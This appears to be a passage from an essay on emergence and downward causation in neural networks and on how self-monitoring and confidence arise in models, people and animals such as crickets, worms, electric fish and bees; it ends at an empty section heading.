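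Bechtel's reply to Kim is less convincing than his account of modules. Closure requires only that physical effects have physical causes, not that anyone could deduce the slope of a hill from Newton's laws. The slope is physical, and so is the arrangement of a network. Kim already includes the relations among the parts in the base, P. Bechtel also says that the phase of the clock at a given time just is the concentrations of the proteins. In the evening, protein in the nucleus blocks the *Per* gene, which is one part acting on another. Still, he gives a good reason for describing the clock as a unit, since a list of its parts without the feedback would not explain the three responses to light.

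More recently, Amin's *The Philosopher's Error* rejects the premise that Kim shares with Craver and Bechtel. Amin argues that a whole can consist of its parts and also act on them as a cause. He relies on the philosopher Lauren Ross's idea that some constraints are causes. Moving a riverbank changes where the river goes, and Amin counts this as causation because changing one thing reliably changes another.

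Amin's example is the connectome, the brain's overall pattern of wiring. He describes a 2022 study in which Weninger and colleagues estimated the energy a brain needs to move from one state of activity to another. States with statistically rare activity, such as those in social tasks, took more energy to reach than common ones. They then compared the actual wiring with a randomised network that kept the same numbers and strengths of connections. The transitions took less energy with the actual wiring, and the difference was largest for the rare states.

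The result supports the claim that wiring matters, but it is little evidence for whole-part causation. Ross defines a constraint as something outside the process it limits, as the bank is outside the river. Amin accordingly describes the connectome as external to the brain states. If so, the states are not parts of the connectome, and its effect on them is not a case of a whole acting on its own parts. The wiring also consists of physical connections between neurons, so Kim would include it in the base. Amin does show that Craver and Bechtel went too far if they meant that all causal talk across levels is unintelligible, because interventions on the connectome are intelligible even if the brain states they change are not parts of it.

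### Derivable only by simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau's account of weak emergence explains why networks so often surprise people who know everything about their parts, which the discussion so far does not. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997), which introduced the account, calls this form of emergence "innocent" and names the study of artificial neural networks among the fields where it is commonplace.

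In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau starts with nominal emergence, the broadest kind, in which a whole has a property that its parts don't have. A circle is round, for example, but the points on it have no shape. This definition is too broad, because anyone who knows that the points are all the same distance from a centre can deduce at once that they form a circle. For weak emergence, Bedau requires that the property can be derived only by simulating the system, stepping through every change in every part.

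Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of square cells, shows the difference. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A flat row of three live cells becomes upright at the next step, then flat again, and alternates for ever, so nobody needs a simulation to know what it will look like at step 1,000. But people learned by running a simulation that one pattern of just five live cells grows and breaks apart for 1,103 steps before it settles into still and regularly repeating pieces.

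By the same test, the synchrony of Kuramoto's oscillators is probably not weakly emergent in the simplest case, because a short formula gives its final strength without simulation. Whether a network property is weakly emergent therefore depends on whether it can be worked out without simulating the network, not on how many parts the network has.

This makes weak emergence seem to be a claim about human knowledge, an objection that *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to the philosopher Jessica Wilson. David Chalmers's own definition, in *Varieties of Emergence*, is explicitly about what is unexpected. Bedau meant his definition as a claim about the systems themselves, since whether a shortcut exists does not depend on whether anyone has found it. In practice, though, people usually know only that they have not found one.

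Since Bedau derives all the causal powers of weakly emergent properties from the parts, he does not dispute Kim's claim that the base is causally sufficient. He also thinks that strong emergence plays no part in current science, and notes that nearly every attempt to find scientific evidence for it returns to Sperry's account of consciousness. Weak emergence gives a good reason to study a network as a whole, since there may be no shorter way to explain its behaviour than to run it. But it does not give the whole any influence on its parts beyond their interactions with one another.

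### The pigeon and the scarlet target

Kim infers that P is the cause of the effect from the fact that P is enough for it. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo attacked this kind of inference with the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but it seems better to say that she pecked because it was red, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

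Yablo held that causes should be proportional to their effects. When a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one, "red" is the proportional cause, because "scarlet" includes too much detail and "coloured" too little. If a mental state is related to its neural base roughly as red is related to scarlet, the mental state may be the proportional cause of what a person does. The neural base would be enough to produce the action, as scarlet is enough to produce the peck, but it would not be the best explanation.

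The comparison is open to doubt. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, the relation between mental and physical properties does not meet the conditions that colours and their shades meet, one of which is that different shades exclude each other. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, offers counterexamples to Yablo's account and recommends dropping the assumption that mental states and their physical bases compete to be the cause.

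James Woodward defends a weaker version of the idea in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021). He cites an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose one quantity, X, determines another, Y, and that Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, it would be strange to deny that this caused Y to be 6 merely because an X of 22 would have had the same result. Woodward agrees. He thinks "the scarlet caused the peck" leaves out the fact that other reds would have had the same effect, but isn't false. In his view, causal claims can be better or worse in this respect.

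Woodward's version is more plausible but less useful against Kim. Yablo wanted the mental cause to replace the neural one. If both causal claims are true and one is merely more informative, Kim can keep the neural cause and treat the mental description as a convenience. Kim himself says we may be able to save downward causal explanation by treating levels as levels of description.

In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies gave a more direct reply. On their account, a cause has to make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and not when it is absent. If Sophie's target had not been red, she would not have pecked. If it had not been scarlet, it might easily have been another shade of red, and she would still have pecked, so the target's being red counts as the cause rather than its being scarlet.

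The woman who slowed down can be a similar case. If a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently, she might still have doubted her answer and slowed down. The doubt, M, then passes the test, but the exact neural activity, P, does not. The connection between doubt and slowing holds at least across the neural realisations that could easily have occurred. This example suggests that Kim was wrong to claim that his argument works equally well if a cause is a condition without which the effect would not have happened.

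The test can also support the view that the parts do the causal work. If a small change in P would have removed the slowing but left the doubt in place, the doubt did not make the difference. Which case holds depends on the particular brain, and researchers try to determine it quantitatively with measures such as effective information.

A property of the whole can also make a difference to what one of its own parts does next, as with Kuramoto's four oscillators. The pull on the first oscillator stayed the same when the positions of the other three changed, so those positions fail the test and the average arrow does better. The arrow describes the whole group, including the first oscillator.

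Strictly, even the arrow contains more detail than the effect requires. If the first oscillator is at 0°, an arrow of length 0.5 at 90° would pull it just as hard as the arrow of length 0.71 at 45°. The right amount of detail depends on the effect being explained, so proportionality does not generally favour wholes over parts. Kim's claim that the phases are enough to determine the next movement also remains true.

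### Voltage and ion channels

Woodward's broader theory of causation, interventionism, also allows causes across levels. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, provided that whatever changes X affects Y only through X. Amin reports that Woodward agrees with Craver and Bechtel that a whole cannot cause its parts, but thinks causal relations hold between variables, and that a variable describing a whole can affect one describing a part. In a single neuron, for example, the voltage across the membrane changes the conductance of ion channels, which are part of the membrane.

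Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse shows why this is not circular. In the model, a potassium channel has four gates, and each is open with probability n. The channel conducts only when all four are open, so its average conductance is proportional to n⁴. At a given voltage,

dn/dt = (n∞ − n)/τ

where n∞ is the value that n approaches at that voltage and τ sets how fast. Suppose the voltage jumps so that n∞ rises from 0.3 to 0.8, with τ at 5 milliseconds. At the moment of the jump, n is still 0.3 and the conductance is still below 1% of its maximum. Five milliseconds later n is about 0.62 and the conductance is about 14%. The flow of ions through the channels then changes the voltage, and the cycle continues. Each influence takes time, as Kim's delayed case requires.

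Woodward's view that the voltage affects the channels but the membrane does not seems reasonable, although Amin finds it odd. The membrane includes the channels, and saying that it acts on them doesn't specify which of its features affects them. The voltage is a better answer because experimenters can set it and watch the channels respond. They have to move charges to do so, but the voltage can still be called a cause. Heating a gas always speeds up its molecules too, and chemists still say that temperature affects how fast a reaction goes.

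It is less clear that the voltage belongs to the whole cell. Each channel responds to the electric field where it sits in the membrane. In a small, compact cell the voltage is nearly the same everywhere, so one number describes both the cell and each channel's surroundings. Along a long nerve fibre the voltage differs from place to place, so the cell has no single voltage that could affect its channels. Kim could accept the compact cell as a case of a whole affecting its parts, because the cell's voltage reduces to the positions of charges on either side of the membrane.

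## Whether self-reflection requires a large network or a second-order part

Philosophers can settle what causes what in a brain without learning why some networks monitor themselves and others don't. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks a mind reflects on itself once it can represent enough of the world. Defenders of the global workspace, a theory of how information becomes available for report, attribute self-reflection to activity that spreads across much of the brain. Both accounts imply that self-reflection is more likely in large, richly connected systems. Higher-order theorists attribute it to a part that represents what the rest of the system is doing, and they set no minimum size.

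### Hofstadter's strange loop

In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to code statements about numbers as numbers, so that a statement of arithmetic could also be about statements of arithmetic. He used this code to build a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof". Arithmetic was rich enough to encode its own formulas, though nobody had designed it for self-reference. Hofstadter thinks selves appear in inanimate matter in a parallel way, and according to Numéro Cinq (2010) he regards this as the central idea of his first book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

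In a brain, symbols play the role of Gödel's code. A symbol in Hofstadter's sense is a pattern of activity, often one that stands for something in the world, such as a dog or a table. *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop* (Congdon, 2025) explains that simple creatures need only a few symbols, while more complex creatures evolve more of them, for more complicated things, until a creature has a symbol for itself. Hofstadter calls this the "I" symbol, and the self-referring pattern it creates is the strange loop.

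Feedback alone is not enough for self-reflection. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker forms a feedback loop but makes only noise, as Science News' *Self as Symbol* points out. The same article compares a mosquito and a person in front of a television. Both receive the same dots from the screen, but only the person sees a football player. People can keep adding symbols without limit, and a system that can represent anything can also represent itself.

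Selfhood therefore comes in degrees. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* gives the example of a fly, which surely has too few symbols for one of them to stand for the fly itself. The same is probably true of a fish, but it is harder to deny that there is someone inside a parakeet or a cat. Hofstadter half-jokingly suggests measuring souls in "hunekers", after a music critic who warned "small-souled men" not to attempt a Chopin étude. Morville's *I Am (Not) A Strange Loop* quotes a passage in which Hofstadter says he believes that a twenty-year-old has much more of a soul than a two-year-old.

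The review in Physics World objects that a system that refers to itself need not be able to think about anything else, even though a mind that can think about anything can think about itself. Gödel's work supports this objection, since his construction needs only arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Addition alone is not enough, so there is a threshold, as Hofstadter's analogy requires, but it is low.

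Having a symbol for oneself is also different from monitoring one's own processing. Physics Today's *I Am a Strange Loop* notes that Gödel's loop closes because the highest level refers to the lowest, whereas in Hofstadter's brain the highest level refers to itself. The "I" symbol stands for a person with a name and a past, and someone can have a rich idea of herself without noticing that she has just pressed the wrong key. Hofstadter's account makes it plausible that only a creature with a large repertoire of symbols can think "I was wrong", but it doesn't explain how the brain works out that the answer was wrong.

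Hofstadter's position on whole-part causation is closer to treating levels as levels of description than to Sperry's view. Stephen Cass, who reviewed the book for *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that Hofstadter considers it pointless to ask whether the small-scale activity or the symbols ultimately determine what the loop does.

### Ignition in a global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised processors, which work unconsciously and in parallel, and a central workspace, which holds very few items and makes them available to all the processors. Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a neuronal version of the theory, in which the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres that link distant areas of the cortex.

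*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* gives three conditions for a person to become conscious of a visual stimulus. First, neurons in the visual cortex must explicitly represent it. Second, their activity must be strong and long enough to reach a second stage of processing, involving parietal and prefrontal areas. Third, the activity must "ignite", meaning that bottom-up signals and top-down amplification sustain each other until neurons across the brain take part in one coherent state. According to *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, ignition starts roughly 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. The information is then available for speech, memory and planning.

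In the simulations in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, every stimulus briefly excited the two areas nearest the input. Only stimuli that lasted longer than a threshold spread to the higher areas and set off lasting activity. That activity involved only a restricted group of neurons spread over many areas, while competing groups fell silent.

Feedback can make a response all-or-nothing, as a simple model shows. A group of neurons has activity x, half of which fades at each step. A stimulus adds 1 at every step while it lasts, and higher areas add another 1 whenever x was above 1.8 at the previous step. Starting from 0, x climbs to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 over the first four steps of the stimulus. If the stimulus stops after three steps, x drops to 0.875 and fades away. If it stops after four, x has already passed 1.8, and the feedback keeps it near 2 indefinitely.

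Workspace theory offers a better reason than Hofstadter's to think that network size matters. A cricket's corollary discharge only has to reach its auditory pathway. A person's doubt about an answer can slow their next response, lower their bet, make them ask for help or come up in conversation a week later. To have all these effects, one signal must reach connected systems for movement, decisions about money, speech and memory. On this view, flexible human self-monitoring needs a large network because the monitoring has so many uses.

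But ignition itself needs very little, since the calculation above has only one variable. Spreading a piece of information also doesn't change what it is about. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, object that on such theories conscious information differs from unconscious information only in being stronger, more stable or more complex. If the brain broadcasts that a light was on the left, every area receives that information without any indication of whether the perception was reliable.

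*Emergent flow theory* notes that researchers also dispute whether a late brain wave associated with ignition reflects conscious processing or only the demands of reporting. The dispute matters less for self-monitoring, because the ability to report is part of what needs to be explained.

### Knowledge for the system

Higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal did much to develop, hold that a person is conscious of something only if she also represents herself as perceiving or knowing it. Timmermans and colleagues use this idea to distinguish sensitivity from awareness. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and a Venus flytrap to movement on its leaves, but neither represents its own sensitivity. Even a system with sophisticated, learned knowledge can lack this kind of self-representation.

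Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, describe a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Its internal activity comes to reflect the grammar that generated the sequence, but the network can use this knowledge only to make predictions. In a phrase they borrow from the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, the knowledge is in the system but not yet knowledge for the system.

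If that is right, adding more first-order processing will not produce self-monitoring. A network that predicted a million sequences would still not represent whether its predictions were good. The opposite possibility, that a very small system could have the second-order part, is easier to examine in a mathematical model.

### Two samples of the same world

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) compare several ways a system could work out its confidence in a decision. In the task they model, dots on a screen are equally likely to move right (+1) or left (−1). The system receives a noisy sample x, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true value, and chooses +1 if x is above zero and −1 otherwise. Its confidence is the probability that the choice was correct, given the information it has.

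In their first-order model, the system uses the same sample to choose and to judge its confidence. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The height of the bell curve at a sample x is then proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2) if the truth is +1 and to exp(−(x + 1)²/2) if it is −1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of exp(2x) in favour of +1. A sample of 0.5 gives odds of 2.72 to 1 and a confidence of 0.73, while a sample of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.52.

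Confidence cannot go below 0.5 in this model, because any sample that favoured −1 would also have made the system choose −1. The system can be unsure of its choice, but it can never judge that the choice was probably wrong. People often make that judgement about their own choices, as Rabbitt's experiments showed.

In the second-order model, the part that judges confidence has its own sample, y, also centred on the truth. It has information about the system's choice but not about x. Suppose the noise in the two samples is independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the system chose +1 and y is −1.

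The sample y gives odds of exp(−2), or 0.135 to 1, that the truth is +1. On this evidence alone, the probability of +1 is only 0.12. But the choice is evidence too. If the truth is +1, x falls above zero 84.1% of the time. If the truth is −1, it does so only 15.9% of the time. A choice of +1 therefore favours +1 by 5.3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.718 to 1, and so

confidence = 0.718 / (1 + 0.718) ≈ 0.42

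The rejected option is now slightly more likely to be right than the chosen one, which is a reason to suspect an error. With these settings, confidence falls below 0.5 whenever y is below about −0.83 after a choice of +1, or above about 0.83 after a choice of −1. This happens on 57% of wrong choices and 3% of correct ones.

A system can also detect its own errors without being second-order. In Fleming and Daw's third model, the system keeps collecting evidence after it has chosen and adds it to what it had. If x is 0.5, the system chooses +1. If the next sample is −1.5, the total is −1 and confidence in the choice drops to 0.12. The choice adds no information because the total already includes the sample that produced it. In the second-order model, the same value of −1 left confidence at 0.42, because the choice gave some information about a sample that the confidence part did not have.

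Another common finding is even less decisive because all three models produce it. People's confidence typically rises with the strength of the stimulus when they are right and falls with it when they are wrong, which looks like insight into their errors. With a single sample, this pattern occurs because a strong stimulus rarely leads to an error, and when it does, the misleading sample is usually close to zero.

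### How closely the samples should agree

In a brain, the noise in x and y is probably correlated, since both depend on the same eyes. Fleming and Daw call this correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.6 and everything else stays the same, confidence in the example falls from 0.42 to 0.34, because the choice adds less information to what y already provides.

In this model, a stronger correlation between the two samples makes self-monitoring worse. As the correlation rises, the samples disagree less often, and at a correlation of 1 with equal noise they are identical, so the system can no longer detect its errors. Fleming and Daw suggest that some patients who lose insight into their own behaviour may have decision and confidence signals that are too closely coupled. They point out that an earlier model of confidence in memory makes the opposite prediction, so experiments could decide between the two models.

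The model also predicts that people should judge their own accuracy better after acting than before, because the action is extra evidence. Their average confidence should be slightly lower. Siedlecka and colleagues tested this with anagrams. People who decided whether a word was the solution before rating their confidence gave ratings that better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones than people who rated first. Their average confidence was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

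*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two later experiments. In both, metacognition again improved when people had information about their own response, but overall confidence fell in only one. Fleming and colleagues had also applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that prepares movements. Pulses that conflicted with a person's response lowered confidence on correct trials, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, while accuracy stayed the same. Together, these results make it quite likely that actions inform confidence, though the evidence for the predicted drop in average confidence is weak.

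Fleming and Daw describe the calculation as the same one a person would use to judge somebody else's decision. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of privileged access. When the noise is independent, the confidence part has no information about x beyond what can be inferred from the choice and its own input from the dots. An observer sitting beside the woman, with an equally good view of the screen and her key presses, could judge her decision just as well. The calculation is metacognition, but it is probably not introspection by the strict definition, which would require the confidence part to carry some trace of x itself.

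The model says nothing directly about size, and Fleming and Daw leave open how neurons might carry out the calculation. In the simplest case, though, the odds above can be written as a sum. With independent noise of 1, the logarithm of the odds that the truth is +1 is

2y + 1.67a

where a is the choice, +1 or −1. In the example this is −2 + 1.67, or −0.33, which converts back to a probability of 0.42. A single artificial unit adds up weighted inputs in just this way, so it can make the central judgement, provided that the rest of the system supplies it with a second useful sample, which in the case of vision may take a great deal of processing.

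### Networks that learn to bet

Pasquali and colleagues built networks that had to learn this kind of judgement. They modelled experiments in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked people to make a decision and then bet a high or low amount on it. People who know when they are right should bet high on correct answers and low on wrong ones.

In two of their three simulations, the first-order network has three layers and learns to reproduce its input at its output. The second-order network has a comparator unit for each pair of input and output units, which computes the difference between them. If the input is (1, 0, 0), an output of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) gives differences of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, and a poorer output of (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) gives 0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. The comparators connect to two units that represent a high and a low bet, and training adjusts these connections so that a high bet follows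 a correct response.

The first simulation concerned GY, a patient with blindsight, meaning he can locate some stimuli he does not consciously see. With faint stimuli in his blind field, he was right 74% of the time but made the advantageous bet on only 32% of trials. Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to tell stimulus positions apart, then tested them on the original patterns and on noisier copies.

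| | Correct | Advantageous bets | High bets after correct responses | High bets after errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 9% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, original patterns | 80% | 66% | 63% | 23% |

Noise barely affected the networks' accuracy but brought their betting down to chance, which Pasquali and colleagues consider a close match to GY. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, make the match less convincing. With noisy patterns, the networks bet high less often overall, but still about four times as often after correct responses as after errors. GY's bets on faint stimuli did not distinguish correct responses from errors.

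The second simulation tested whether the ability to bet carries over to new material, in this case strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the second-order network on random patterns. They then reset the first-order network, froze the second-order one and introduced the grammar. After short training, the networks classified 72% of strings correctly and bet advantageously on 56% of trials. After longer training, these figures were 98% and 65%.

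The betting does seem to have carried over to the grammar, because the second-order network had never been trained on it, but the network did not bet well. After long training, betting high every time would have been advantageous on 98% of trials, yet the networks bet low on about a third of their correct answers.

The third simulation was a card game with four decks, some of which pay better in the long run. The second-order network had no comparators this time and received input from the first-order network's hidden units. Both networks learned from wins and losses during play. When the second-order network learned slowly, betting improved later than deck choice, as it does in people. When it learned fast, the two improved together. Pasquali and colleagues think this second-order network represented the content of the first-order network's knowledge but not its accuracy, so they don't count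 this as knowledge for the system.

They also say that none of these networks is conscious. These models of self-monitoring show that a second-order part can be a simple addition to an ordinary network and can learn its task, but they don't show that the human brain works this way. In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues later made the larger claim that the brain continuously learns to redescribe its own activity to itself, and that consciousness is the brain's theory about itself.

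### The classifier objection

A sceptic can reply that the betting units are just another classifier. The first-order network sorts letters and the second-order network sorts patterns of error, but both do so by adding up weighted inputs and picking the larger output. Since every layer of an ordinary network already takes its input from the layer before, it is hard to see why connecting one classifier to the output of another should count as reflection.

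Peter Carruthers and Jonathon Crystal make a similar objection to experiments on animals. In one common test, an animal sees a pattern, waits, and can then either pick it out from several others or decline the test and take a smaller reward. Animals that decline when they have forgotten seem to know what they remember, but as *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* explains, an animal might decline whenever the pattern looked complicated. Carruthers and Crystal argue that even a response to an internal cue, such as a faint memory, can be first-order, because the animal may respond to the cue without representing it as a memory.

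The objection is sometimes right. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* describes an experiment in which people rated how much control they felt over an event. Their ratings depended on both the delay before the event and the visual noise. First-order and second-order models both predicted this, but only the second-order model required people to represent how noisy their own perception was. The researchers concluded that the ratings did not involve metacognition.

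Defenders of second-order parts can accept that these parts are classifiers and say that the important thing is what they classify. A smoke alarm and a smoke alarm tester may contain similar circuits, but only the tester detects the state of an alarm. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* describes a proposal that the brain has a discriminator that tells whether a signal came from the world or from the brain itself. This discriminator is a classifier, but it sorts the brain's own states by where they came from.

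Under the stricter criterion in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, a meta-representation is non-trivial only when it represents the process that turns inputs into internal states, for instance through the network's weights or the joint pattern of its inputs and outputs. Reading a state that the process has produced is not enough. The comparators of Pasquali and colleagues fall somewhere in between, because they register how well the first-order network reproduced one input but not how it did so.

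How the system uses an error signal also matters. A signal that tracks errors but affects nothing is at most monitoring without control. It is more natural to call the signal a judgement about the system's own performance if it lowers a bet, slows the next response and still works when the task changes. The transfer to a new grammar is some evidence of this, though the networks used the signal only for betting.

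The one-unit formula suggests a sharper test of content. The weight of 1.67 on the choice reflects how reliable the system's choices are. If the noise in the choice sample doubles to 2, while the confidence sample stays as reliable as before and nothing in the outside world changes, the system chooses correctly only 69% of the time and the right weight falls to 0.81. For the same choice of +1 and confidence sample of −1, confidence should then fall from 0.42 to 0.23. A classifier with fixed weights would still give 0.42, whereas a part that represents the system's own reliability would correct the weight.

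## How many neurons self-monitoring needs

A single artificial unit could in principle judge whether a decision was right, but that does not show that any small nervous system contains such a unit. Biologists have looked for monitoring signals in animals from worms to people, and in several cases have identified the cells involved. The cell counts can be misleading, because a signal about an animal's own movement may pass through a single neuron while making the movement and sensing its effects take many more.

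### One pair of neurons in a cricket

Roger Sperry introduced the term "corollary discharge" in 1950, long before he argued that the mind controls neurons. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, he rotated one eye of a puffer fish by 180 degrees and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the midbrain that received input from the rotated eye. In the same year, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt reported that flies with their heads turned upside down also circled.

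A resting fly turns to follow the scene when the scene moves. The scene also moves across its eyes when the fly itself turns, but the reflex does not occur then. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the fly's brain subtracts the visual motion that its own command to turn should cause. If that motion is +1, the visual input is normally also +1, and the subtraction leaves nothing to react to. With the head reversed, the input is −1 and the subtraction leaves −2, so the fly keeps turning to correct a motion that its turning makes worse. If turning simply switched the reflex off, reversing the head should have changed nothing.

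These experiments showed that such a signal exists but not which neurons carry it. Poulet and Hedwig found those neurons in the field cricket, whose hearing is less sensitive while it sings. They first had to rule out sensations from the moving wings as the cause of this change. When they removed one forewing, the cricket moved the other as if singing but made no sound, and its auditory neurons still received inhibition in time with the wing strokes. They then cut all the motor and sensory nerves except the auditory ones. The isolated nervous system kept producing the rhythm of the song, which physiologists call fictive singing, and the inhibition still came with each beat, so only the motor command itself could be causing it.

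Poulet and Hedwig then recorded simultaneously from one neuron in the middle of the thorax and from auditory neurons. Making this neuron fire inhibited the auditory neurons, and silencing it during song removed the inhibition. The neuron takes no part in producing the song. According to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*, it runs along the length of the cricket's nervous system and connects directly to neurons in the auditory pathway.

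The cricket has one such neuron on each side, so "single" means a single pair. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, tested whether the same pair also covers the cricket's sense of wind. Hairs at the rear of the abdomen detect the air pushed ahead of an approaching predator, and giant neurons then trigger an escape. A singing male stirs the air with his wings, yet he can sing for hours without triggering this escape. In six fictively singing crickets, one of these giant neurons fired 40% to 95% less in response to puffs of air that coincided with the song. Paired recordings showed that the pair that acts on hearing was not responsible, which suggests that separate neurons handle wind.

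One pair of cells in the cricket signals to one sense when the wings are about to make a sound. These cells carry no information about whether the song came out well, and the cricket therefore has no general monitor of its own behaviour.

### Self-motion in a worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. When it crawls towards warmth, it alternates between forward runs and brief reversals. Ji, Venkatachalam and colleagues recorded from a neuron called AIY, which receives its main input from a temperature sensor (*Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit*, 2021). During forward runs, AIY on average became more active when the worm warmed and less active when it cooled. During reversals, it hardly responded to temperature. Even at a constant temperature, its activity rose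 at the start of each run and fell at the start of each reversal.

AIY promotes forward movement, but its activity still followed the worm's movement when Ji and colleagues blocked the cell's chemical output with a toxin. This suggests that the activity does not follow the movement only because AIY helps to cause it. The signal also does not seem to depend on sensing the body's motion, because in paralysed worms AIY's activity still rose and fell in step with the neurons that command movement. When the researchers killed RIM, a neuron that connects to those command neurons, AIY lost its movement signal and responded to temperature whether the worm was going forwards or backwards.

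Worms without RIM were also worse at keeping up a forward run. A worm weaves as it climbs a temperature gradient, so even a run in the right direction includes moments of cooling, and the movement signal seems to stop these moments from ending the run. A signal about what the worm is doing thus helps determine whether it goes on doing it, which fits the definition of self-monitoring better than the damping of the cricket's hearing does. AIY and RIM are each a left-right pair, so this case depends on four identified cells along with the command neurons. (Killing RIM shows that the signal needs it, not that the signal passes through it.)

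Some signals may need less than a whole cell. In another worm neuron, RIA, different stretches of one unbranched fibre carry signals about the animal's own movement independently of each other.

### Predictions that electric fish learn

African mormyrid fish produce brief electric pulses to communicate and detect nearby objects. A fish's own pulse interferes with detecting other fishes' pulses, but the fish needs it to detect objects such as rocks. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how the group of neurons that commands each pulse also excites a chain of small relay groups. One branch of this chain inhibits the first stage of the pathway that detects other fishes' pulses, just before the fish's own pulse reaches it. Another branch strengthens responses in the pathway that detects nearby objects.

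The fish also detects the weak electric fields of its prey, and neither blocking nor boosting would help with this sense. After each pulse, the receptors for these fields stay disturbed for about a tenth of a second, so blocking them for that long would often leave the fish unable to sense its prey. Curtis Bell studied this pathway in fish given a drug that silenced the electric organ but left the command for each pulse intact. He delivered an artificial pulse with every command. Neurons in the pathway responded strongly at first, but after several minutes the response had nearly gone. When Bell stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, with a pattern that was roughly the original response turned upside down. Over time this response faded too.

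A single rule can produce all three results. Suppose the pulse adds s spikes per second to a neuron's firing, and the copy of the command adds a correction, c, which starts at zero. After each command, c changes by −0.2 × (s + c), so the excess firing shrinks by a fifth each time. If s is 10, the excess is 10 after the first pulse, then 8, then 6.4, and about 1 after ten rounds of learning, when the correction is about −9. If the experimenter then removes the pulse, s becomes 0 and the neuron fires about 9 spikes per second less than usual, which is the inverted response. Over ten more commands, the same rule shrinks the correction to about −1.

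In the fish, synapses that carry the copy of the command seem to follow this kind of rule, weakening when they are active just before the neuron fires. They are in a layered structure, similar to the cerebellum, where many fibres cross many cells. A prediction that the animal can correct from experience therefore takes much more tissue than a fixed filter, though most of that tissue repeats the same simple arrangement.

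Other parts of the fish's system have to adjust to changes in its body, such as when testosterone lengthens the pulse, which can happen over a few days. Martin Jarzyna recorded at every step of the corollary discharge pathway within individual fish, according to WashU's *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* (2026). He and his colleagues compared species and hormone-treated fish whose pulses differed in length. Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies* reports that the timing adjustments converge on one small relay group in the pathway.

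The corresponding signal in humans carries more detail, though the evidence for it is less direct. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes experiments in which people say "ah" and later listen to a recording of it. The auditory cortex responds less to the live sound than to the recording, but the reduction disappears if the experimenters distort the voice as the person speaks, so the brain must have some expectation of how the voice will sound. People with schizophrenia show less of this reduction on average, which may help explain why some of them hear their own thoughts as other people's voices. Silent inner speech also seems to dampen the auditory cortex. If so, a mechanism that crickets use for their wings also helps people recognise thoughts as their own, though it doesn't help them judge whether those thoughts are correct.

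### Bees that avoid hard choices

In 2013 Clint Perry and Andrew Barron tested honeybees, whose brains have roughly a million neurons, for something closer to confidence. Free-flying bees chose between visual targets. They got sugar water for a correct choice and a bitter liquid for a wrong one, but they could also leave without choosing. The bees left more often when the targets were hard to tell apart, which raised the proportion of their choices that were correct. They also opted out appropriately in a new task. Perry and Barron compared the bees' performance with that of primates in similar tests, but also discussed whether simple association could explain the bees' behavior.

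However, hard stimuli can become unpleasant in themselves. A bee that has often tasted the bitter liquid after seeing two similar targets could learn to fly off whenever targets look similar, which would improve its score without any self-monitoring. Suppose a bee is right on 90% of easy trials and 60% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it always chooses, it scores 75%. If it skips a random half of the hard trials, it scores 80% on the rest, but it is still right on only 60% of the hard trials it accepts.

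The bees also opted out in a new task, which counts against the idea that they had merely learned which targets to avoid. But another first-order explanation is that a bee attracted about equally to both targets may hover between them until the exit attracts it more. This requires three competing responses, but no representation of the bee's chance of being right. A stronger test would compare accuracy on identical stimuli when the bee can leave and when it cannot. If the bee monitors something about its own state on each trial, it should be more accurate on trials it chooses to complete than on trials it must complete.

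### A dish with almost as many neurons

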